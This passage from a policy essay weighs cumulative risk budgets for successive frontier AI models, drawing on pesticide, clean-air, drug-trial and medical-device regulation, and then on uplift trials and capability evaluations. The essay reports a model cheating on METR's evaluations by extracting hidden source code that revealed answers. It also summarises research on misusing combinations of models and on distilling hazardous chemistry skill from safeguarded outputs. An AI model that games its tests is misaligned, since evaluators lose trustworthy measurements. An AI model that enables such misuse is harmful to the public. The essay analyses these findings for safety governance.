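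The EPA can count exposure because chemists can measure residues on food and toxicologists can test which doses cause harm. When data on a new pesticide are missing, it makes pessimistic assumptions, such as residues as high as the manufacturer's proposed legal limit. An AI regulator could similarly count a high default risk against the budget for any model whose developer has not produced a better estimate.

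The insecticide chlorpyrifos shows what can happen when a risk cup is too full. EPA's *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocations* (2021) revoked every permitted residue on food because the agency could not conclude that aggregate exposure was safe. According to EPA, a federal court threw out this decision in 2023, which made all the uses legal again. The court had pointed to the agency's own finding that a limited set of uses was, in the words of the National Law Review, "fitting in the risk cup". EPA's *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocation* (2024) proposed to keep the permitted residues on 11 crops and revoke the rest.

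A full budget therefore doesn't determine which uses should end. The EPA could at least propose withdrawing older approvals to reduce the total, and AI developers can likewise withdraw older models that they still control.

### What an AI budget would count

We searched for a worked-out risk budget for successive frontier models and found none, though one may exist. The closest we found is in *CENTRY*, which divides the risk of one AI system among its data, hardware and models, then adds the three parts. *CENTRY* describes this addition as a working approximation, because the parts can interact and people cannot always tell from a system's behaviour which part caused a problem. It could be just as hard to tell which of several AI models caused a harm.

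An AI risk budget also has no natural unit like micrograms of soot. The obvious choice is the probability of a stated event, such as an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. But then the risk of an attack that kills 900 people would not count against the budget, and the risk of one that kills a million would count the same as an equally likely one that kills 1,001. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting separate budgets for events of different sizes.

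*CENTRY* instead uses expected harm, or severity multiplied by likelihood. Expected harms add up exactly, even when the models' failures are related. However, a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.001% chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths, and many people would consider the second much worse. A budget in expected deaths would also let a developer accept a tiny chance of an enormous accident in exchange for preventing many small ones.

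Separate budgets for each type of harm would prevent that trade. If the limits were 0.3% for biological attacks, 0.5% for cyberattacks and 0.2% for loss of control, the chance of at least one of the three would be no more than 1%, by the union bound. But developers might use up one budget while having plenty left in another.

Outcomes are also a poor check on whether draws were reported honestly. Instruments can show that an area's air is dirtier than its permits imply. But if the true risk of a catastrophe over ten years were 5% instead of the reported 1%, there would still be a 95% chance that no catastrophe occurred.

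### Periods, refills and past luck

The Clean Air Act and the risk cup limit current levels of pollution and pesticide exposure. If a factory closes or a manufacturer withdraws a pesticide, the level falls, and other factories can emit more or other pesticides can be used. Privacy loss can't be reversed, because nobody can make an attacker forget an answer. A budget for the total probability of a catastrophe resembles the privacy budget, since risk from past years still counts toward the total.

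A developer might object that risk from past years shouldn't restrict the next model. After six years, the developer in the ten-model example has accumulated a risk of 0.849%, but the catastrophe has not happened, and those six years do not make the next model more dangerous. The rule can also produce odd results. If the next model carries a yearly risk of 0.16%, the developer can't use it for a full year, although it is safer than the sixth successor, which passed.

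The objection is right about the next year's risk, but it would apply equally after every year without a catastrophe. If developers got their draws back each time, they could run all ten successors, and the total risk over the decade would again be about 1.7%. To limit the total, people have to commit to the budget before they know whether they will be lucky, and accept that it will sometimes block a model they would otherwise approve.

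Few people would want a budget that never refills, because a single mistake in setting *B* could then block AI development permanently. But refilling weakens the guarantee. A new 1% budget every decade allows a total risk of up to 9.6% over a century. If the budget instead starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total risk stays below 2% forever. Regulators could set such a schedule in advance and require developers to become steadily safer.

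How the budget refills also matters. If it resets on a fixed date, developers could use 1% just before that date and another 1% just after. They might also rush out models to use up whatever is left. With a rolling window, each risk counts against the budget for ten years from the day it was taken, so developers could never use more than 1% in any ten-year period.

A long period also lets developers use the whole budget quickly. A model with a yearly risk of 1% could use it up in the first year. Regulators could prevent this by adding a yearly ceiling of, say, 0.2%, much as the Clean Air Act combines its increments with a national standard.

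### Retired models and open weights

If a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can count the model's risk against the budget year by year. For example, it might reserve 0.33% for three years of use at 0.11% a year, withdraw the model after the first year, and return the unused 0.22% to the budget.

A model may still pose a risk after its developer stops offering it, because someone could steal the weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommends that if developers can't confidently reduce a model's severe risks, they should not deploy it, should protect it from theft, and should consider deleting it. A retired model with similar capabilities raises the same concern. Its developer could keep deducting a small amount from its risk budget until it deletes the weights, which would give it a reason to delete models it no longer needs.

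Nobody can recall open weights, so developers would have to count an open model's future risk when they release it. A model with a yearly risk of 0.05% would add 0.1% to the total if its developer kept control of it and used it for two years, but 0.5% if the developer released the weights at the start of a ten-year budget period. The model will still be available when the next period begins, so the next budget would have to start with part of it already used. If regulators forgot this at each reset, the risk from old models would accumulate without being counted.

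The later risk may also differ from the estimate. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that new ways of fine-tuning a model or building it into a larger system could make it more dangerous after release. Suppose analysts discover after two years that the yearly risk is 0.10%, not 0.05%. The developer of a closed model can fix it or withdraw it. With open weights, the remaining eight years will add 0.4 percentage points more risk than estimated, and other models will have to use that much less of the budget.

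An open-weight release doesn't always use much of the risk budget. If improving defences cut the model's risk by 20% every year, its cumulative risk never exceeds 0.25%, however long people keep using it. A model that duplicates open weights already available may add almost no risk. But the developer has to establish that the total will be small before the release, because it can't correct a mistake afterwards.

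### Credit for reducing other risks

Some models also reduce existing risks. A model that finds software flaws, for example, may help companies fix them before attackers can use them. Suppose it adds 0.10 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack but reduces the risk from older models by 0.15 points. The total risk falls by 0.05 points, but a budget that counted only the added risk could still block the model.

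Developers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate such credits, and several of them might claim credit for fixing the same flaws. The harm may also come before the benefit, since attackers can use a model on the day of its release but companies may take months to install the fixes. A cautious regulator would count the full risk at release and grant the credit only once there was evidence that the defences worked. The Clean Air Act has a comparable safeguard. Stensvaag explains that a factory's emissions cut makes room for others only if the lower limit is legally enforceable.

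It is harder to decide whether a reduction in one kind of risk should offset an increase in another. A model might lower the chance of a natural pandemic by 0.3 points and add 0.3 points of loss-of-control risk. The overall chance of a catastrophe would be about the same, but if the reduction were subtracted from the AI total, *B* would no longer limit the risk from AI. A regulator that wanted to allow such trades would need a budget for catastrophes from all causes, including those AI developers don't create.

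US pesticide law allows a limited trade of this kind. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets some pesticides exceed the normal limit for harms such as cancer, where regulators assume that no dose is safe. One ground for this exception is that the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk than its residue creates. Even then, the risk may not exceed ten times the normal limit in a year or twice the normal limit over a lifetime. Over a seventy-year life, a person could face the tenfold risk for less than eight years if the risk stayed at the normal limit for the rest. An AI budget could limit credits in the same way, letting risk exceed the normal limit somewhat in a single year but by much less over the whole period.

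## Whether small steps have added up in practice

The ten-model example assumes that every successor is riskier than the last. In practice, risk might rise and fall from one approval to the next, or decline over time, and a fixed limit would then be unnecessary. Medicine is a good place to check because regulators have approved medical products for decades by comparing them with earlier ones, and researchers can trace some of the resulting chains in public records.

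### Successive drug trials

When an effective treatment exists, doctors generally consider it unethical to give trial patients a placebo instead. Researchers therefore often run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is at most slightly less effective than an existing one. A small loss of effectiveness may be worth accepting if the new drug is easier to take or has fewer side effects. But if each accepted drug becomes the standard for testing the next, the losses could add up, a problem statisticians call "bio-creep".

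In theory, bio-creep could be severe. Suppose each new drug must keep at least half the benefit of the drug it replaces. If every drug keeps exactly half, the third replacement has an eighth of the original benefit, and the tenth has about a thousandth.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of eleven trials to find out how often this would happen. The first trial in each series compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo suffered the outcome under study at 1.5 times the rate of those on the drug. Each later trial compared the current standard with a new drug that had a randomly drawn true effect. The new drug passed if the data showed with enough confidence that it kept at least half the standard's benefit. If its estimated benefit was also higher than the standard's, it became the next standard.

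They ran 1,000 series under each set of conditions and counted how many ever led to the approval of an ineffective drug, meaning one that cut the rate of bad outcomes by less than about a tenth. Some of these drugs were harmful (worse than a placebo). The table gives the results for one group of fairly small trials.

| Conditions | Series that approved an ineffective drug | Series that approved a harmful drug |
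|---|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 0.6% | 0% |
| The share of patients who respond varies at random | 1.4% | 0% |
| The share who respond falls from 95% to 45% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| The share falls, and new drugs are on average slightly worse than the current standard | 19.2% | 9.9% |
| As above, and researchers ignore their uncertainty about the standard | 35.2% | 21.6% |

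In the first row, some new drugs were better than the standard and others were worse, so the standard's quality rose and fell without declining steadily. After eleven trials, the median standard was as good as the first drug.

Creep became common when new drugs tended to be worse than the current standard. In the last two rows, patients on a typical new drug suffered the outcome about 10% more often than patients on the standard. That increase is close to the one in the ten-model example, but in about four-fifths of the series in the fourth row, no ineffective drug was ever approved. Many of the worse candidates failed their trials, whereas every successor in the ten-model example passes.

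Everson-Stewart and Emerson got almost the same results whether the comparator was always the approved drug with the best estimated effect or the one that gave a useless drug the best chance of passing. However, they tested this only under the conditions in the first row, where creep was already rare, and they did not test a comparator that stayed fixed throughout the series.

Larger trials helped less than one might hope. In the worst case with a falling share of responders, 16.3% of series led to the approval of an ineffective drug when each trial ended after 100 bad outcomes, and 10.2% did when each trial ended after 500.

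Errors at the start of a series of trials also carried through to the end. When a series eventually led to the approval of an ineffective drug, the first trial had usually greatly overestimated the first drug's benefit. The ineffective drugs typically appeared late, around the ninth trial.

This happens because researchers estimate each new drug's effect against a placebo by adding up the differences along the chain, and the errors add up too. On the logarithmic scale used in the simulations, the first drug's true benefit was 0.41, and a trial with 100 outcomes had a standard error of 0.2. After a chain of four such trials, the standard error is 0.4, almost as large as the first drug's benefit. Anyone who kept a running total of risk for successive AI models would face the same difficulty.

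Real drug trials could allow creep, although that doesn't prove it has occurred. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the largest loss of benefit allowed in each of 174 real trials. They then simulated the trials, assuming that 69% of the new treatments were truly worse than the old ones. In the median trial, a treatment that passed had a 56% chance of being worse. If only half of the new treatments were truly worse, about 36% of those that passed would be worse on average. These figures count any loss, however small, and don't measure losses across successive generations of treatments.

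*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine trials, recommends basing the permitted loss at least partly on the comparator's original placebo trials. This would partly restore a fixed baseline.

The drug simulations suggest that a chain of comparisons is dangerous mainly when the candidates consistently tend to be worse. Frontier models have this tendency in one respect. Developers release a successor because it can do more than the last model, and some of what it can do will be harmful unless safeguards also improve.

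### Hip implants and vaginal mesh

Nearly all medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. According to FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), the two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs significantly, the new device must also be as safe and effective as the predicate.

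As written, this rule is stricter than the 10% allowance in the ten-model example, because it permits no loss of safety. But a manufacturer can often show equivalence without a clinical trial, so a device could be somewhat worse without the manufacturer or the FDA noticing. The manufacturer also proposes the predicate, whereas the FDA's rule on modifying an existing device counts changes from the last version the agency cleared.

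Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, found 95 different devices in the ancestry of one problematic implant. They point out that many of the devices manufacturers use as predicates have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that some are no longer in use. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) reports that metal-on-metal hips entered the market without clinical trials, and that patients often needed repeat surgery, at a rate at least four times that for traditional hip replacements.

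So a long chain of clearances did end in a device clearly worse than the alternative. But the ancestry doesn't show whether the risk rose slightly at each step or mostly at one. For example, the FDA sometimes lets a manufacturer combine features from several predicates, and the combination could be much riskier than any of them.

Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues did a similar study of mesh that surgeons implant through the vagina to support organs that have slipped out of place (*Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*). They traced 61 devices back to two ancestors, a mesh cleared in 1985 and a sling cleared in 1996. None of the manufacturers' applications for the 61 devices contained clinical trial evidence. For the products whose clearance they could date, the first randomised trial appeared a median of five years after clearance, and in one case fourteen.

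Trials eventually linked permanent mesh to more repeat operations and more bladder damage than surgery using the patient's own tissue, though mesh may reduce the chance that the prolapse returns. In 2012 the FDA issued 119 orders for safety studies. In response to 79 of them, the manufacturer stopped selling the device. By March 2017 only seven studies were recruiting patients, and none had reported results. In January 2016 the FDA moved this kind of mesh to its highest risk class, which requires a stricter form of approval.

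The mesh study shows that if nobody has tested the first device in a chain, equivalence to it is little evidence that the next sixty are safe. The study doesn't show that the sixtieth was more dangerous than the first, because there were no trials to compare. Surgeons had used the 1985 mesh for hernias since the 1950s, so part of the problem may have been a new use of an old material.

### Inherited defects

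*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) gives stronger evidence that defects pass down a chain. It covers devices that were subject to a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Devices cleared on the basis of a predicate with such a recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as devices in a matched comparison group, though the plausible range was wide, from 3.6 to 11.4 times. UCSF explains that a manufacturer may still use a predicate that another company has voluntarily recalled, as long as the FDA did not order it off the market and no court found it misbranded.

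This could happen even if risk did not build up from one device to the next. A descendant that shares its predicate's defect may be only as dangerous as the predicate. Some types of device may also be harder to make safely, although the matching was meant to reduce that problem.

Comparison with a predicate doesn't explain every recall, either. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes an analysis of 193 high-risk devices that went through the FDA's stricter route between 2014 and 2023. Most features of the devices and of the studies behind their approval were not significantly associated with later recalls. The researchers concluded that assessment before release can't replace monitoring afterwards.

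Over chains of successive medical devices, what the devices do has changed, as well as how well they do it. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) reports that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 descended directly from devices without AI. In radiology, the task the AI performed often changed along the chain. The analysis found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components.

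Few recalls could mean that the devices are safe, or that nobody has looked closely enough. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* cites a study of 1,357 AI devices, only three of which had been tested to see whether they improved patients' health. A device that misses a few more tumours than its predecessor could stay on the market for years before anyone connected it with the missed diagnoses.

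### The FDA's proposed remedies

In 2018 the FDA considered drawing public attention to devices whose predicates were more than ten years old, because it wanted manufacturers to compare new devices with more modern technology. This would have made the baseline move faster, which is sensible if newer devices are usually safer but counterproductive if risk is gradually increasing.

After reading public comments, the FDA decided that age was a poor guide. An old implant may have a long record of safe use, while a newer software device may have better protection against hackers. In September 2023 it proposed that manufacturers instead choose predicates that:

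- went through clearance based on well-established methods;
- perform at least as safely and as well as expected;
- have no unresolved safety problems related to their design or use;
- have had no recall related to their design.

These practices would make it harder for a new device to inherit a known defect. They would do less about a gradual decline too small for anyone to notice, since each device in the chain could meet all four conditions. They would also be voluntary, and the FDA has not adopted them. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists the draft as "Under Construction". According to RAPS (2025), the device maker Abbott asked the agency to withdraw it and two related drafts.

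### Capability gains in frontier models

Frontier AI has no regulatory clearance records to trace, so the nearest evidence comes from tests of successive models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score. In one of its tables, the record score rose 35.5 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro over 22 steps. The median step was about 1 point and the average was 1.6.

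The median and average differ because the steps were uneven. If eleven of the steps were no more than about 1 point each, they contributed at most about 11 points in total, and the other eleven contributed at least 24. A rule requiring extra scrutiny only for models that beat the record by more than 1 point would have caught roughly half of the record-breaking models and passed the rest as minor improvements.

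The size of the steps also depends on how many companies are competing. If twice as many had released models over the same period, the record might have risen just as far in smaller steps. A developer that compared each of its new models with its own previous one would usually have seen a larger gain than the step in the record.

These points measure capability, and nobody knows how to convert them into risk. A model might gain a point by getting better at mathematics, which has little to do with most catastrophes. Tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, allowing each 10 million tokens. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6.

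That is an average gain of about 1.4 steps per model, which might not look alarming in any one comparison. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps. A user could therefore get much further with the same model by using more tokens, so the risk from an approved model can grow even if its developer never updates it. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens and completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

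Small improvements can matter a lot in a long attack, because an attacker may gain little until the last step. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at each of 32 steps and can't recover from a failure. If that chance is 90%, the model completes the whole attack 3.4% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. A developer that measured only the success rate per step would record the change from 90% to 95% as a gain of 5 percentage points, although it makes the model almost six times as likely to complete the attack.

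AISI's network had no staff watching for intruders, so its results don't show how often the models would succeed against a well-defended company. But they show a dangerous ability growing across successive models, which is one condition for a ratchet.

### Models that are more dangerous in combination

Risk could also accumulate because attackers can use several models together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that is more willing to help. The capable model did the difficult but harmless-looking parts of a task, and the weaker one did the easy but harmful parts.

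In some experiments, a person divided the task. In others, the weaker model wrote harmless related problems, sent them to the capable model, and used the answers to complete the original task. The pairs produced insecure code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets much more often than either model did alone.

This early evidence comes from models that are now old and tasks far short of a catastrophe. A 2026 follow-up, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, concerns a more serious danger. The researchers trained open-weight models on a safeguarded frontier model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. On hazardous chemistry tasks, this closed about 40% of the gap between the open-weight models and a frontier model without safeguards. The method worked better with more capable frontier models.

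If this holds more widely, releasing a well-protected model can make older open-weight models more dangerous. A developer that tests only whether its new model answers harmful questions would miss the effect. Each new model can also be paired with every earlier one, so ten models form 45 pairs and an eleventh adds ten more. Most pairs probably add no risk, since an attacker would choose the most capable model and the least restricted one, but developers can't easily tell in advance which pairs matter.

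### Replacement and better defences

The strongest reason to doubt the ratchet is that new models often replace old ones. If attackers always use the best model available, the 22 record-breaking models on Epoch's table don't create 22 separate risks. This argument holds only under the conditions for constant misuse risk discussed earlier, and the combination experiments are evidence against one of them. Even where it holds, it shows only that the risks of old and new models shouldn't be added together. The best available model can still be more dangerous than the best one was three years ago, as AISI's results suggest.

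Defences, such as Mozilla's fixes for flaws that AI found in Firefox, might cancel out that increase. Developers have also added safeguards, so a released model may refuse to carry out an attack that it could complete in a test. If defences and safeguards improve as fast as capabilities, the yearly risk could stay level or fall while every capability score rises.

For cyberattacks, this is plausible enough that AISI's results alone can't settle the matter. It is less plausible for biological weapons, where companies can't protect people as quickly as they can update a browser. For loss of control, better monitoring may reduce the risk, but the intrusion at Hugging Face shows that safeguards don't automatically keep up.

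A ratchet also requires that models pass because the baseline has moved. If a developer instead compared each model with a fixed threshold, or made no careful comparison, total risk could still have grown, but a different baseline would not have prevented it. The public evidence that capability has risen is therefore much stronger than the evidence that relative tests have allowed risk to rise.

### Evidence that could settle the question

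Researchers could learn more by testing a series of models under two sets of conditions. One set would stay the same every year, like AISI's network. The other would include current defences and the safeguards on each model as released. If success rates rose on the unchanged network but stayed flat on the updated one, defences would be keeping pace with the models. If both rose, the case for a ratchet would be much stronger, especially if the developers' own reports had described each step as small.

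Analysts could also count actual harms, as medical researchers count repeat hip operations. Suppose one kind of AI-assisted attack happens 100 times a year, and each new model raises the rate by 10%. Chance alone would often change the yearly count by about 10, so nobody could reliably detect the effect of one model. After ten models, the average would be 259 a year, and the increase would be obvious. They would still have to separate the effect of AI from changes in reporting, the number of attackers and the number of targets.

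Researchers can't count catastrophes that have never happened, so they would have to infer the trend from smaller attacks, near misses and controlled tests. They could be wrong if a catastrophe depends on an ability that smaller attacks don't need.

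## Whether added risk can be measured against a frozen baseline

An uplift trial is the controlled test that comes closest to measuring added risk. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. Only one group may use an AI model, and the other serves as the control. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in other ways, so the difference in their success rates estimates the model's uplift.

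The tools researchers give the control group determine the baseline. To compare a model with the present world, they would let the control group use every model already available. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons refers to the tools of 2021, so applying it would require them to limit a control group recruited today to those tools.

Developers seldom have such trials to rely on. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a 2026 framework for measuring harmful uplift, notes that current evaluations rarely compare models with conventional tools. Most existing trials are also small. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants.

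### A trial with 153 novices

The largest trial in a real biology laboratory took place between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with harmless materials. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

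The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a short course in using AI, but no instruction in laboratory methods. They had to work out a procedure themselves and choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. One group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The control group could use the internet but not AI.

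The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks. One more success in the first group and one fewer in the second would have reversed the order.

Other results leaned towards a benefit. In the group with AI, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, which suggested that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

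That interval is too wide to show whether risk is rising from one model to the next. In the ten-model example, the tenth successor is 2.59 times as risky as the starting model. If success rates stand in for risk, the interval includes both an increase of that size and no increase.

Experts and forecasters greatly overestimated both how many participants would finish the core tasks and how much difference AI would make. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with AI would finish the core tasks.

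No comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a newer uplift study, but its participants reproduced the results of scientific papers by computer. AI agents helped them finish sooner and recover when they got stuck. With five participants and 20 papers, the study could not show whether the benefit differed between fields, and it has no direct bearing on weapons.

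### How many people a small difference takes

Suppose a proportion *p*₁ of the control group succeeds and a proportion *p*₂ of the group with AI does. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people they need in each group is then roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

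The difference is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the required size of the trial. The table starts from a success rate of 6%, close to the control group's rate in the laboratory trial.

| Increase to detect | Success rates | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One 10% step | 6.0% and 6.6% | About 25,700 |
| One percentage point | 6.0% and 7.0% | About 9,500 |
| Five 10% steps | 6.0% and 9.7% | About 840 |
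| A doubling | 6.0% and 12.0% | About 355 |
| Ten 10% steps | 6.0% and 15.6% | About 160 |

Hong and colleagues had planned for a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, which they could have detected with about 75 people per group. They later calculated that, because so few people finished, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

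Larger trials are expensive. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial that could detect a rise from 6% to 7% would cost about $236 million. The actual cost would be lower because many costs are fixed, but the researchers would still have to find 19,000 novices and enough laboratory benches. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter limit of 0.5% on the chance of a false alarm for new claims. That would raise the number of participants to about 32,400, or 16,200 per group.

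A small trial will probably find no significant uplift whether or not there is any. A rule that allowed release unless a trial found significant uplift would therefore give developers a reason to run small trials. A safer rule would require them to show that the uplift is below the limit. But even if a model gave no help, a developer would need about 24,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that it raised a 6% success rate by less than a tenth. For successes this rare, trials could realistically enforce a limit of a doubling, but not of a one-tenth increase.

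### Comparing ten models with the baseline or with each other

A frozen baseline makes added risk easier to measure in one important way, because small increases can add up to a large one over successive models. Suppose ten successive models each raise novices' success rate by 10% relative to the model before, taking it from 6% to 15.6%, and researchers can test 1,000 people per group.

If each model is tested only against its predecessor, each trial has less than a 15% chance of detecting the increase. Testing against the frozen baseline will probably reveal it by the fifth successor, but by then the success rate will have risen by 61%.

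Researchers could also estimate the total by adding up the ten small differences. The true total is 9.6 percentage points. A single trial of the tenth model against the original baseline, with 2,000 people, would measure it to within about 2.7 points either way. Ten separate trials would use 20,000 people, but their sum would have a margin of about 8.3 points because the errors accumulate, as they did in the chains of drug trials.

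Most of this extra error comes from measuring the same model twice, once as the new model and once as the older model in the next comparison. If researchers tested each model on one group and used that result in both comparisons, the errors for the models between the first and last would cancel. The sum of the comparisons would be as accurate as the direct comparison, as long as the tasks and the kinds of people taking part never changed.

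Systematic errors accumulate faster than random ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that participants often use AI less than researchers expect. If that made every trial understate uplift by 0.3 points, the sum of ten trials would understate it by 3 points, whereas one comparison with the frozen baseline might understate it by only 0.3.

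### Recreating the tools of 2021

A frozen baseline is difficult to use because researchers have to recreate it. Hong and colleagues came fairly close to removing AI. They gave participants laptops and phones with restricted access, blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, and prohibited email and messaging. Participants could read discussion forums but not post questions. Still, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

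But this control group used the internet of 2025, including any web pages written with AI and any scientific methods published since 2021. The trial's baseline was therefore present-day tools other than AI, not the tools of 2021. Researchers could get closer to a 2021 baseline by giving the control group an archived copy of the web, but the archive might be harder to search than the web was in 2021. If so, the control group would do worse, and the trial would overstate how much the model helps.

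Researchers cannot remove what participants have already learned from AI. A student who has used chatbots for three years may know more biology because of them, which would make uplift look too small, or may have become worse at finding information without them, which would make it look too large. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study, predicts that most such trials will recruit college students who already know how to use AI. Researchers could recruit people who have never used it, but those people will become harder to find every year and less representative of the population.

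Hong and colleagues gave both groups a short course in using AI, which reduced the chance that the treatment group would fail because its members did not know how to question a model. If only that group had taken the course, the trial would have measured the effect of the course as well as that of the model. But the course also made the control group even less like the people of 2021.

### Archived models and recorded control groups

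A baseline that includes AI models, such as the best ones available in 2023, requires access to those models, which developers often withdraw or alter. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was designing its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Results from before and after such a change come from different models.

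The laboratory trial had a similar problem. Its participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out, partway through the eight weeks, so the result reflects access to a changing set of models and can't be attributed to any one of them. This is realistic, since an attacker would also switch to newer models, but it gives little help to a developer deciding about a single release.

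Developers could preserve a baseline by keeping a fixed copy of each model, with its settings and filters, and letting approved researchers use it. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed favour this approach. Open-weight models are easier to preserve because anyone can store a copy.

With a recorded control group, researchers would test people without AI once and compare later models with those results, instead of recreating past conditions every time. METR's post argues that the laboratory trial has already helped establish how well novices do without AI, which experts used to disagree about. But the control group's five successes among 76 people are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to about 14%. A later trial that relied only on this control group could not reliably detect a rise of less than about 8 percentage points, no matter how many people it gave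 a model to.

A recorded control group would therefore have to be much larger, and researchers would have to recruit it soon, while people with little experience of AI are still easy to find. They could add a small new control group to each later trial. If the new group did much better or worse than the recorded one, they would know that recruitment, teaching or the laboratory had changed. It is too late to collect new data for 2021.

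Both groups would also have to do the same tasks in every trial. Paskov and colleagues report support for shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the cost among many organisations. They warn that researchers may then settle on what is easy to measure instead of what matters. Fixed tasks could also leak into the data used to train later models, which would score higher without being more dangerous.

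### Results that depend on the yardstick

Measured uplift can differ widely between tasks, even with the same kind of control group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study of computer-based biology tests, found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making the odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one long virology exercise, however, people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it 0.582, which is not a clear difference. A developer that chose its test after seeing these results could report a large uplift or none.

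The difference between computer tests and laboratory work may partly be because a model can answer a written question correctly but can't do the physical work, and novices may not recognise its mistakes. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, applies two standard social science concepts, validity and reliability, to this problem. A measure is valid if it reflects what it is meant to measure, and reliable if different evaluators get consistent results. For example, a quiz about viruses may be highly reliable but still be a poor measure of who could make a virus.

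METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unreliable a measure can become. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This is a kind of frozen baseline, because the human times do not change when a new model comes out. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

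| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. That is a larger gap than thirty successive increases of 10% would produce. The scoring rule also affects how the model ranks against other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

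METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, so it judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It had reasoned similarly about an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it called a "low-risk incremental improvement" although the model's time horizon could have been anywhere from 75 to 350 minutes. Both judgements may well be right. But when evaluators can't measure a model precisely, they tend to compare it with similar models and the trend, and those comparisons are the least likely to reveal a gradual increase in risk.

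### Saturated tests and models that recognise them

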